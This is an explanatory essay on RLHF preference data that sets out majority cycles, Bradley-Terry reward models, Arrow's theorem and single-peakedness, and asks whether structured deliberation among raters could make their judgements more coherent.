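# Can structured deliberation among raters produce more coherent preference data for AI alignment?

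## What are preference data, and what does it mean for them to be coherent?

Preference data are records of which of two or more answers from a language model a person judged better. Companies that build AI assistants use these records to train models on matters that are hard to write down as rules, such as what tone suits a worried user or when a warning becomes a nuisance. The people who make the judgements, called raters, normally work alone, and the developer pools their judgements afterwards. Raters could instead exchange reasons before giving a final judgement, which might make the data more coherent. Whether it is reasonable to expect this depends a good deal on what "coherent" means, and the word can mean at least four things.

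### From judgements to a model's behaviour

The standard way to use preference data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The RLHF Book, an online textbook by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, divides it into three steps. A developer first trains a language model to follow instructions. The developer then gathers preference data and uses them to train a separate reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number that is higher for answers people would tend to prefer. Finally, the language model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Raters never see most of these answers, so the reward model's scores substitute for their judgments.

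As of 2026, RLHF is one of several training stages, along with training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, as in mathematics. Developers use preference data where no such check exists, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the book. AI models now supply some of the judgements, but developers do not publish what share.

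Lambert's *Preference Data* describes how a single record is made. A rater sees a prompt with two answers and marks a point on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some scales have a midpoint for ties, but the eight-point scale Anthropic used in its early work did not, so raters had to choose one answer. Developers usually discard the strength of the preference before training and keep only which answer was chosen and which was rejected. Both answers may be wrong, because the record shows only which one the rater preferred.

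To turn these pairs into scores, a developer needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. Most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

P(A over B) is the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B. The answers' scores, r(A) and r(B), can be positive or negative. The function exp raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power in the brackets, which always gives a positive number. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(A)), as Lambert does in *Lecture 2*, shows that the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50 per cent when the scores are equal, two-thirds when A's score is 0.69 higher, and about 95 per cent when A's score is 3 higher.

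Training uses the formula to infer scores from the raters' choices. For each record, the reward model scores both answers, and the formula converts the scores into a probability for the rater's actual choice. The penalty, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it is about 0.1 when the probability is 90 per cent and 2.3 when it is 10 per cent. An algorithm then adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce the average loss over the whole dataset. Next, the algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the average score that the reward model gives its answers, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original language model.

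The formula does not identify the rater. Every record goes into one average, as though a single person with slightly inconsistent judgement had made all the choices. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) object in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that when raters differ, this amounts to holding an unacknowledged vote under rules that nobody has examined.

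### Three raters and a cycle

Suppose a user asks an AI model how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. The model produces three responses: a full answer with figures (A), a cautious answer with general warnings and advice to ask a pharmacist (B), and a refusal (C). Three raters rank them.

- Rater 1 ranks them ABC. Information is useful, and more of it is better.
- Rater 2 ranks them BCA. The figures could help someone do harm, but the user should get some help.
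- Rater 3 ranks them CAB. An assistant should stay out of medicine, and if it does answer, a vague answer is the worst kind.

None of these rankings is silly. Put the answers to a vote in pairs, though, and the group has no ranking at all.

| Pair | For the first | For the second | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | Raters 1 and 3 | Rater 2 | A, two to one |
| B against C | Raters 1 and 2 | Rater 3 | B, two to one |
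| C against A | Raters 2 and 3 | Rater 1 | C, two to one |

This is a majority cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) opens with the same three rankings. Whichever answer the group picks, two of its three members prefer the same alternative, so there is no Condorcet winner, meaning an option that beats every other in a pairwise majority vote.

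No set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce the two-to-one majorities in these nine votes. A would have to score 0.69 above B, B 0.69 above C, and C 0.69 above A. The gaps from A around the circle and back to A must add up to zero, but these add up to 2.08.

The loss is lowest when each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A takes part in six votes and wins three, two against B and one against C. B and C also win three of their six. Equal scores predict three wins out of six for every answer, so they are the best fit. The formula then gives 50 per cent for each pair, although the votes on each pair split two to one. Even a reward model that reaches the lowest loss available to it on these data therefore predicts the raters' choices no better than a coin toss would. Adding more raters in the same proportions, even three thousand, would still produce equal scores.

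*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan et al., 2023) proved the general result that Bradley-Terry training on a mixed group of raters orders the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by position. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. In the cycle above, A, B and C get three points each. Raters who were indifferent, or who split evenly between ABC and CBA, would also produce equal scores, so we cannot tell a cycle from indifference by the scores alone.

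Training may not preserve a tie, even if a tie seems fair. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) considered a three-person cycle of this kind and pointed out that random variation in training would probably give one option a slightly higher score, which would then bias the language model towards it. The assistant in the example might end up refusing nearly every time because of chance. The penalty for drifting reduces this effect, but it does so by holding the model close to its starting habits, which no rater chose.

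A more flexible reward model would not solve the problem. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, dropped the Bradley-Terry formula and required only that the majority's choice in each pair get the higher score. They proved that, barring exact ties, such scores exist if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. Both groups also explore methods that do without scores, working directly with the pairwise majorities and letting the language model vary its answer. In the example, each answer would then appear a third of the time. That represents the group faithfully, but probably none of the three raters wanted an assistant that refuses at random one time in three.

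When there is no cycle, faithful scores exist, but training may not find them. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example with five people and three colours. Three people rank blue, red, green, and two rank red, green, blue. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, so there is no cycle and blue is the clear winner. But the Borda count gives red seven points, blue six and green two, and a reward model trained on these comparisons would rank red first. This failure comes from how the votes are combined, so better raters would not fix it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues more generally that every method of learning from preferences is in effect a voting rule, whether or not anyone chose it as one.

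### Why a better voting rule is not enough

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet all of these conditions: it accepts every possible set of individual rankings, always produces an ordering without cycles, ranks one option above another whenever everyone does, orders each pair based only on how people rank that pair, and doesn't let one fixed person decide the result. Any rule that never produces cycles must therefore violate at least one of the other conditions.

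The Borda count violates the condition about pairs, which is why the presence of green could make red win. Other rules fail in different ways, and the choice among them matters most when the majority preferences form a cycle. Conitzer and colleagues construct an example of such a cycle with 23 voters and apply three well-known rules to the same ballots. The Borda count elects C. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, elects A. Ranked pairs, which here drops the narrowest majority, elects B. A developer can always pick a rule and get a winner, but in such a case the winner depends as much on the rule as on the raters.

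That leaves Arrow's requirement that the rule work for every possible set of rankings. Majority voting produces no cycles if people's actual rankings fall into a suitable pattern. The best known is single-peakedness, where the options fit on one line and everyone likes them less the further they lie from a personal favourite. Discussion is one of the few things that might produce such a pattern, since it can change the rankings before anyone combines them.

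### Four senses of coherence

Coherent data can mean that each rater's own preferences are transitive, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. All three raters in the example have transitive preferences, but the group's preferences still form a cycle. Lambert notes that real raters' preferences may not be transitive, particularly for complex answers. One person might prefer A to B for its clarity, B to C for its helpfulness and C to A for its safety. Liu and colleagues assume that no rater has such preferences, reasoning that a model could not be aligned with even a single rater who did. In practice, these cycles are easy to miss because they can't appear in the data when a rater sees only one pair of answers per prompt.

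Stability is separate from transitivity. A rater's preferences are stable if the rater gives the same verdict when shown the same pair on another occasion. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, lists reasons why the verdict might change: tiredness, mood, the examples the rater has just seen, and the framing of the question. Suppose Rater 1 ranks ABC in March and CBA in April. Both rankings are transitive, but together they are close to useless. The rater with cyclic preferences, however, may repeat the same cycle every month. The chapter suggests discussion before labelling to reduce noise in each rater's verdicts, which is different from removing a majority cycle.

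In a third sense, a group's majority preferences are coherent if they contain no cycle. This determines whether any reward model could match the majority on every pair. Because it is a property of the group rather than of any individual rater, checking each rater's work more carefully will not reveal whether it holds.

Finally, coherence can mean that raters judge on a shared dimension, which requires them to agree on what the choice is about and to place the answers in the same order along that dimension. The raters in the example don't, since Rater 1 is judging usefulness, Rater 2 is judging risk, and Rater 3 holds something like the view that a job is worth doing properly or not at all. *Two Concepts of Agreement* (List, 2002) distinguishes "meta-level" agreement about what is at issue, which includes sharing a dimension, from substantive agreement on what to choose. A shared dimension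 can prevent cycles, but a lack of cycles is poor evidence that raters share one. *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* (List, 2017) explains that cycles need a rather even spread of opposing rankings, and that in a large group even a slight imbalance of the right kind makes them very unlikely. Raters who apply quite different standards may therefore still produce a majority ranking without cycles.

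A dataset can meet some of the four criteria and fail others, in practice as well as in theory, and how often current datasets fail each one has to be measured. None of the four is the same as agreement. Suppose two raters rank ABC and one ranks CBA, all three consider only how much risk to accept, and all three keep their rankings from month to month. Their data pass every test above, yet the third rater disagrees with the other two about every pair. Raters can also agree without meeting all four criteria. A group with one unanimous ranking cannot have a majority cycle, but its members may have reached that ranking for unrelated reasons, one because A is accurate and another because A is long, and they may change their minds next week.

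Coherent judgements can also be wrong. Raters are prone to favour long answers and flattering ones, and the four tests can't detect a bias that every rater shares. If all the raters prefer the longer answer about painkillers, and that answer gives the wrong dose, the data will still pass. Condorcet showed that the chance of a correct majority approaches certainty as voters are added, provided that one of two options is correct and each voter is more likely than not to choose it, independently of the others. Coherence is not among these conditions. List adds that discussion may improve people's judgement while making their errors less independent, so it could make the majority more or less accurate overall. On some questions, such as how blunt an assistant should be, there may be no correct answer.

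### What counts as deliberation

Deliberation here means exchanging reasons, on the basis of balanced information, before making a final judgement. This is close to List's working definition, a procedure "designed to promote substantive, balanced, and civil discussion". Substantive discussion is about the options and the reasons for preferring one to another, which can include personal experience. In balanced discussion, different perspectives get a hearing, and in civil discussion, people treat each other with respect. The definition depends on how the discussion is set up, not on its outcome, so a discussion that changes nobody's mind still qualifies. List also distinguishes talk that replaces voting, by continuing until there is a consensus or a compromise, from talk that comes before a vote. The second kind is the natural one for preference data, with raters talking first and then each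 recording a judgement.

Several cheaper procedures resemble deliberation but leave out the exchange of reasons. One is to show raters how the others voted. Rater 2 might then switch just because two colleagues prefer the full answer to the cautious one, without learning anything about painkillers or risk.

Written guidelines do contain reasons, sometimes many pages of them. OpenAI's instructions to the raters for InstructGPT, its 2022 model, explained how to weigh helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Such guidelines may well give raters a shared dimension. But the reasons go only from the developer to the rater, usually before anyone has seen the answers. If Rater 3 notices something about vague medical advice that the guidelines don't cover, they give Rater 3 no way to tell the other raters.

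Developers can also send disputed cases to an expert. If the expert ranks all three answers afresh, the cycle disappears, because one person's transitive ranking cannot contain a cycle. Arrow's last condition excludes this arrangement, in which one person's ranking stands whatever the others think. It may still be sensible where the expert knows the right dose and the raters do not, but none of the three raters learns why the other two disagreed.

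## How incoherent are the preference data now used to train AI?

Developers keep most of their current preference data private, so the evidence comes from public datasets and small experiments. Researchers have often measured disagreement between raters. They have less often checked whether a rater gives the same verdict twice, and they have almost never counted majority cycles among answers to a single prompt.

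### Disagreement between raters

On subjective tasks, raters can agree barely more often than chance. For *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a paper on steering the reasoning of language models, people picked the more persuasive argument in each pair. Two people agreed 56.0 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.118. The sample (n = 288) excludes anyone who failed either of two attention checks, so inattention probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

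Some disagreement comes from the questions themselves. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) drew 150 pairs of answers from six datasets and had three annotators sort them. The annotators classed between 100 and 106 of the prompts as having more than one correct answer, like a question about the best season of the year (the paper's totals don't quite add up). So on about two-thirds of the prompts, two careful raters could disagree without either making a mistake. In 26 pairs the answers were paraphrases of each other, so a rater who had to choose was more or less guessing.

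The annotators also estimated how ten people would split on each pair, and the researchers compared these estimates with a popular reward model's predictions. The correlation was 0.802 for prompts with one correct answer and 0.572 for prompts with several. Guesses about other people's preferences are an unreliable benchmark, but the difference between the two correlations is large.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge whether answers to 107 prompts were acceptable. Each prompt had three answers, judged by three people. On 79.4 per cent of the prompts, a majority accepted two or more answers. For example, a model asked when Malaysia became independent could defensibly answer 1957, when Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. But the percentage is less informative than it looks, because participants accepted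 65 per cent of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The participants' written justifications, some of which defend a losing answer on coherent local or cultural grounds, are better evidence than this percentage.

Raters' traits explain little of the variation in their ratings. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts, many of them deliberately borderline, for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. In separate analyses, the content of the prompts accounted for 27.3 per cent of the variation in ratings, and the raters' demographic and psychological traits for 2.3 per cent, or 6.9 per cent once the analysis allowed traits to interact. People who had seen more abuse online tended to give higher ratings, and more educated people lower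 ones, but a developer could not use these patterns to predict most individual disagreements. Because the participants rated users' requests, the findings may not apply to disagreement about models' answers.

### Instability within a rater

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0 per cent of the time. "Slightly better" ratings were so unreliable that the researchers left them out of later tests.

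Suppose a rater has a favourite in every pair but records it only 80 per cent of the time. The chance that the rater gives the same verdict twice is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. Two raters with identical favourites and that error rate would also agree only 68 per cent of the time, and their errors would look like differences of opinion. Without repeat judgements, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement between raters is genuine. The sample here is tiny, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way, but few preference datasets contain any repeats.

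Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two existing datasets, PluriHarms and PRISM, for pairs of similar items scored by the same person. In PRISM, about 1,500 people in 75 countries scored chatbots' answers. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. This was true of 35.7 per cent of 673 pairs in PluriHarms and 19.9 per cent of 683 pairs in PRISM.

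The PRISM figure is hard to interpret because the researchers matched pairs mainly on the prompt. Only 44 of the 136 inconsistent pairs share the same prompt, answer and model. In many of the others, the person may have given different scores because the answers differed. Some of the 44 do show large gaps. One person, for example, scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The cleanest evidence comes from three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that make the same request in different words. The scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of the 281 comparisons.

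The paper's abstract also reports that filtering out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The researchers identified these raters with a different measure, which involves no repeat judgements. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and child harm, then divided the variance of each rater's scores within a theme by the average variance of random groups of the same size from that rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores were as scattered within the theme as across unrelated prompts. But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in severity, so a rater who gives a mild privacy question 5 and a request for help with stalking 95 will have a high ratio, even though the scores may reflect a real difference in harm.

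The 18.6 per cent is also difficult to trace. An appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote, counting scores above 50 as harmful. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3 per cent), and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11 (7.3 per cent). Together these make 28, or 18.7 per cent, which may be the source of the headline figure, though this isn't stated in the paper. Since either half flips some verdicts, part of the effect probably comes from changing the panel at all when prompts are borderline. The more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, so the choice of raters matters, but the result may reflect how strict the raters were more than how consistent they were.

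### Intransitive judgements and majority cycles

The clearest counts of intransitive judgements concern AI judges, which now replace some human raters. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of comparisons between long answers, includes a test of how often each of three models judged three answers to one question in a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. GPT-4o produced a cycle in 4.7 per cent of cases, Llama-4 in 12.2 per cent and Gemini-2.5 in 15.3 per cent. Coin tosses would produce one in 25 per cent, since two of the eight possible sets of three verdicts are cycles. Comparable figures for human raters are hard to find.

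The best available evidence on groups of people comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) analysed 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairings of 32 models. The gaps between models' scores should sum to zero around any loop (from A to B, B to C, and C back to A), but Xing found a remainder larger than sampling noise would explain (p = 0.007). However, the votes compare models across many prompts, and such a remainder can exist without a majority cycle, in which most voters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

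Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer A to B, 60 per cent prefer A to C, and 88 per cent prefer B to C. A beats both B and C, so there is no cycle. But no set of scores can match these percentages, and a reward model would rank B first because B gets the most votes in total. Xing shows that limited attention alone can produce such patterns. C's flaws may be obvious, while A's advantage over B takes effort to notice. A narrow majority can therefore mean either that two answers are about equally good or that most raters missed an important difference.

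Most preference datasets have too few raters per prompt to reveal a majority cycle. Detecting one requires at least three answers to the same prompt and several people judging all three pairs, but Padmakumar and colleagues note that usually one rater judges one pair. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) also describes the comparisons as sparse. Richer datasets have other limitations. Chua and colleagues collected yes-or-no verdicts, whose counts can't form a cycle, and PluriHarms has 100 raters per item but no answers to compare.

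A missing comparison can also hide a cycle and make the data look coherent. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that when majorities are cyclic, the scores a reward model learns depend on which pairs the raters compared. In the painkiller example, if nobody compares the refusal (C) with the full answer (A), the remaining majorities rank A first and C last, but if nobody compares A with B, they rank B first and A last.

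### How many cycles should we expect?

Without counts, the natural baseline is chance. Three options have six possible rankings, so three voters can combine them in 216 ways. A cycle occurs only if the voters hold ABC, BCA and CAB, or the reverse of those three rankings. Each set can be assigned to the voters in six ways, so 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 5.6 per cent, produce a cycle. In a very large group whose members pick rankings at random, the figure rises to about 8.8 per cent. Liu and colleagues got about 6 per cent by drawing at random the share of a population that holds each ranking.

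Liu and colleagues proved that with three or more raters, the probability of at least one cycle approaches certainty exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. The proof covers random rankings and a model in which some answers are more popular than others, provided the differences in popularity stay within fixed bounds.

A cycle may do no harm, because an answer outside it might still beat every other answer. But the chance that such an answer, called a Condorcet winner, exists also falls towards zero as the number of answers grows. With three raters, the chance falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of answers, so halving it takes about four times as many answers. It is less clear whether this matters in practice, because language models often produce many versions of one answer, as Halpern and colleagues point out, and it hardly matters which of several paraphrases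 wins.

Real electorates seem to show fewer cycles than the baseline, mainly because people don't pick rankings at random. Voters share information and often a left-right view of politics, and if opinion leans consistently one way, the votes of a large electorate will almost always reflect that. Cycles do occur, and Liu and colleagues cite Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard's 2001 work as an example. Some may go unnoticed because many elections record only each voter's first choice.

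Small panels of raters get much less of this protection. If 55 per cent of a population prefers A to B, a random panel of three will favour B about 43 per cent of the time. A panel can therefore show a cycle that doesn't exist in the population, or miss one that does. Distinguishing a 55 per cent majority from an even split with the usual 95 per cent confidence takes nearly 400 raters.

### What causes the incoherence?

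The main causes of incoherence are carelessness, unclear instructions, mixed standards and conflicting values. No one knows how much each contributes to any large preference dataset, but Ghafouri and colleagues used their own judgement to classify the 44 repeated items from PRISM. They judged that 25 concerned content such as greetings, on which people are unlikely to have a real preference. Another 14 involved answers that would be rated differently under different reasonable standards, and four looked like misreadings. They thought the rater had a real but unsettled view in only one case, the kind they suggest deliberation might clarify.

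Discussion is a poor remedy for carelessness. Exchanging reasons won't give raters a firm opinion about the right score for "Hi there!", and attention checks catch slips with less effort. But careful raters also miss things. If one rater notices that an answer gives the wrong dose of painkiller, telling the others could correct their judgements too. Xing argues that a procedure helps to the extent that it raises attention where it matters, and discussion might do that.

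Even instructions that look simple can be unclear. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" might mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Raters would probably discover this quickly by talking to each other, but the developer would still need to rewrite the instructions. Otherwise each group of raters might settle on its own meaning, and the pooled data would continue to mix different meanings.

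Better instructions won't remove mixed standards entirely, because many answers are good in one respect and bad in another. One PRISM participant scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Exchanging reasons seems most promising in cases like this, because raters can find out which qualities the others are judging and may agree on which matters most for the prompt.

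Conflicting values are harder to shift. Chua and colleagues cite a survey of young Malaysians in which 49 per cent supported ethnic-based privileges and 48 per cent preferred equal treatment. Even a good discussion might not change either group's view. The data could still become more coherent if both groups came to rank the answers along the same spectrum.

### Modelling disagreement instead of reducing it

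If raters' values really do conflict, a developer could keep the disagreement and change the training method. Padmakumar and colleagues made a small change of this kind. They used a language model to simulate ten verdicts on each pair, then set a margin that ranged from 0 when the verdicts split evenly to 1 when they were unanimous. A larger margin made the training loss push the reward model to separate the two scores further. The correlation with estimated preferences rose from 0.572 to 0.626 on prompts with several correct answers and barely changed on the others. The improvement is modest, and the method relies on a language model to predict how people would disagree.

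Halpern, Micha and two colleagues went further in 2025 by proposing pairwise calibrated rewards, which replace the single reward model with a collection. For every pair of answers, the share of reward models that score the first higher should match the share of people who prefer it. Three equally weighted reward models that rank the painkiller answers ABC, BCA and CAB would reproduce the two-to-one majorities that no single set of scores can. The developer still has to decide which reward model a given user's assistant should follow.

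Methods that work directly with pairwise majorities can represent a cycle within a single language model by varying its answers, as Maura-Rivero and colleagues confirmed in a simulation. But they don't preserve every kind of disagreement. Liu and colleagues proved that under Nash learning, a leading method of this type, the optimal model gives only the Condorcet winner, the answer a majority prefers to each alternative, whenever one exists. If 51 per cent of people prefer one of two answers, that model never gives the answer the other 49 per cent prefer.

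All of these methods largely take the recorded votes at face value, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should first check whether the votes express preferences at all. If raters all favour the same answer but record that preference only 80 per cent of the time, their votes split four to one, and a perfectly calibrated collection of reward models would devote a fifth of its models to an answer that nobody prefers. The votes would be the same if one rater in five really preferred that answer, and the allocation would then be correct. A developer has to collect repeat judgements or ask the raters for their reasons to tell the two situations apart.

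## How could discussion remove a majority cycle?

Discussion can remove a majority cycle even if the raters still disagree about which answer is best. In the painkiller example, only one rater needs to swap two answers. Rater 3 ranked the refusal first, the full answer second and the cautious answer last (CAB). Suppose that after hearing the others, Rater 3 starts judging the answers by risk. The refusal carries the least risk, the cautious answer some, and the full answer the most. Rater 3 still ranks the refusal first but now puts the cautious answer above the full one (CBA).

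The rankings are now ABC, BCA and CBA. The cautious answer beats both the full answer and the refusal two to one, and the refusal beats the full answer two to one. The majority ranking is therefore BCA, with no cycle, although each rater still has a different favourite.

### Rankings that fit on one line

The rankings became single-peaked. Ordered by risk, the answers form a line: A, B, C. A ranking is single-peaked on that line if it falls steadily as you move away from the favourite in either direction. ABC, BAC, BCA and CBA all qualify. ACB and CAB do not, because they start at one end and jump over the middle to the other.

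Any one ranking is single-peaked on some line, since you can lay the options out in the order of the ranking. The condition matters only when the same line must fit everyone's ranking. With three options, the rankings fit on one line if at least one option is nobody's last choice, because that option can go in the middle. Originally each answer was somebody's last choice, but after Rater 3's change nobody puts B last, so B can go in the middle.

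The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if an odd number of voters have rankings that are single-peaked on one line, the median voter's favourite is a Condorcet winner. The median voter, here Rater 2, is the one in the middle when voters are ordered by the position of their favourites. The median voter prefers their own favourite to any option on its left. Voters whose favourites lie further right also prefer the median voter's favourite to that option, because the option is further away from them in the same direction. Together they are more than half the group. The same argument works for options on the right.

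Single-peaked rankings also rule out cycles among the other options. If you remove the winner, the rankings of the options that remain are still single-peaked, so one of those options beats all the others. Repeating this gives a majority ranking in which every option beats everything below it.

*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) points out two further attractions. People can see the winner as a compromise on a dimension they share, and nobody can gain by voting dishonestly. For instance, Rater 1's favourite is already at the left-hand end, so Rater 1 could not pull the median further left by giving a false ranking.

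Without a cycle, a reward model can assign scores that agree with every majority preference. In the painkiller example, training would produce such scores, because the Borda count now gives B four points, C three and A two, which matches the majority ranking. But discussion that produced single-peaked rankings would not guarantee this result. In Maura-Rivero and colleagues' three-colour example, the rankings are single-peaked because nobody puts red last, yet a reward model puts red above blue, the majority's choice.

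### Measuring how close a group comes

In a large group, the rankings are rarely all single-peaked on one line, so researchers measure how close the group comes. Proximity to single-peakedness is S = m/n, where n is the number of people and m is the size of the largest subgroup whose rankings are all single-peaked on the same line. In the painkiller example, Rater 3's change raises S from 2/3 to 1.

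If nobody reports ties, the lowest possible value of S with k options is 2^(k−1)/k!. There are k! possible rankings, and 2^(k−1) of them are single-peaked on any given line. By symmetry, each person's ranking fits that same fraction of all possible lines. An average line therefore fits that fraction of the group, and the best line fits at least as many people as the average. The minimum is 2/3 for three options, 1/3 for four and 2/15 for five, so a value of 0.67 is the lowest possible score with three options but well above the minimum with five.

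A low S does not guarantee a cycle. Three raters can rank three options in 48 ways that give S = 2/3, and only 12 of those produce a majority cycle.

A high S does not guarantee that there is no cycle either. Take 101 raters, of whom 50 rank ABC, 50 rank BCA and one ranks CAB. S is 0.99, yet A beats B by 51 to 50, B beats C by 100 to 1, and C beats A by 51 to 50. One rater can create a cycle only when the others are split very evenly. When List and colleagues generated a million random sets of rankings over three options, they found that a Condorcet winner existed more often when S was higher. A rise in S is evidence that cycles have become less likely, but a developer still has to count the majorities to know whether one remains.

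### Why might talking produce a shared line?

The main hypothesis, which Christian List developed in his work on meta-agreement, has three steps. People first settle on a common dimension for thinking about the choice. They then agree on where each option lies along it. Finally, each person picks a favourite position and ranks options lower the further they lie from it.

List and colleagues illustrate the steps with energy policy. As people discuss coal, gas and wind, they may notice that some sources are cheap but dirty and others clean but expensive, so the options can be compared along a dimension from low cost to low pollution. Next they learn that coal belongs at one end, wind at the other and gas between them. Someone who cares most about the environment then ranks wind first, gas second and coal third, while someone who cares most about cost ranks them in the opposite order. The two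 disagree about every pair of options, but they agree on the dimension and on where each option sits along it.

A person could also go through these steps alone. Discussion gives them a reason to do so, because people who must justify a ranking to others tend to look for considerations that the others will recognise.

People may also reach the same rankings in a shallower way, by copying the ranking they associate with a party or a leader they trust. If the leaders' own rankings fit on a line, the copies will too. Raters might similarly defer to a colleague who says she used to be a pharmacist. Copying also raises S, but it doesn't give the raters a shared dimension. List and colleagues suggest distinguishing the two explanations by looking at how much people learned. If S rises most among those who learned most, copying is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They tested this with deliberative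 polls, in which a random sample of citizens discusses an issue over a weekend.

### Is meta-agreement too much to ask?

Ottonelli and Porello (2012) argue in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement* that meta-agreement is so demanding that full agreement on a ranking may sometimes be easier to reach, even though meta-agreement lets people keep different favourites.

Their argument begins with the words people use to justify a choice. "Safe" is a term of praise, and hardly anyone defends an answer as the least safe one. If the painkiller raters agreed that only safety mattered, and agreed on which answers were safer, they would all rank the answers the same way. They can share a dimension and still disagree only if it has a value at each end, such as usefulness and safety. The two values must also be exact opposites, so that one answer is more useful than another if and only if it is less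 safe.

The three painkiller answers more or less meet that condition, but the condition would probably fail with a fourth answer that gives the figures along with a poisons helpline. Raters might well judge the new answer both more useful and safer than the cautious one. The order by usefulness would then no longer be the reverse of the order by safety, so all four answers would not fit on a single line from useful to safe.

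People also have to agree on the facts. Ottonelli and Porello observe that political opponents often share a goal but disagree about which policy would serve it. Similarly, Rater 3 might agree that the answers should be ranked by risk, yet think the cautious answer is the riskiest because a worried user who gets only vague warnings will guess the dose. Rater 3's original ranking, CAB, would then already order the answers from safest to most dangerous, as Rater 3 sees them. Discussing values further would not change that ranking, but evidence about what users do next might.

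The last of List's three steps depends on rationality. Once people agree on the dimension and the facts, a ranking that isn't single-peaked is supposed to be a mistake. Ottonelli and Porello discuss Jonathan Aldred's counterexample of someone who likes very short hair and very long hair but nothing in between. They reply that such a person is really judging something other than length, such as how cool the hair looks. This reply saves the theory, but it means we can tell whether people share a dimension only by checking whether their rankings fit it. It also allows anyone with an unusual ranking to be accused of irrationality. I do not see why a rater who thinks a job is worth doing properly or not at all should have to accept that accusation.

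Their final objection is that meta-agreement conflicts with pluralism, because people differ in how they describe a choice as well as in what they choose. Supporters of gender quotas, for example, may all appeal to equality but mean different things by it. They can agree on the policy while keeping those differences, but meta-agreement would require them all to adopt one meaning.

These objections are stronger against meta-agreement as an ideal than against the claim that discussion makes cycles rarer. S can rise when only some people come to share a dimension, and Ottonelli and Porello accept that deliberation could produce single-peaked rankings without any meta-agreement. The worry about pluralism is a practical one for developers, because a panel could reach coherent rankings by dropping a consideration that only one rater had noticed, and the final data would not show that this had happened.

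### What simulated discussions show

Since real groups rarely rank the same options before and after talking, several researchers have simulated the process. Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, built the best-known model. Simulated people start with random rankings of three options and take turns announcing them. After each announcement, every listener moves to the ranking r with the lowest value of

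b × d(own, r)² + (1 − b) × d(announced, r)²

Here b is the weight, from 0 to 1, that listeners give their own view, and d is the distance between two rankings. One of the model's three distance measures adds 2 for every pair of options that the rankings put in opposite orders.

Suppose Rater 3 (CAB) hears Rater 2 announce BCA. The two rankings disagree on two pairs, so the distance between them is 4. With b at 0.5, keeping CAB carries a penalty of 0.5 × 4² = 8, and so does adopting BCA. CBA lies halfway, at distance 2 from each, and its penalty is only 4. Rater 3 therefore moves to CBA, the same change that removed the cycle before, though this time nobody mentioned risk or gave any other reason.

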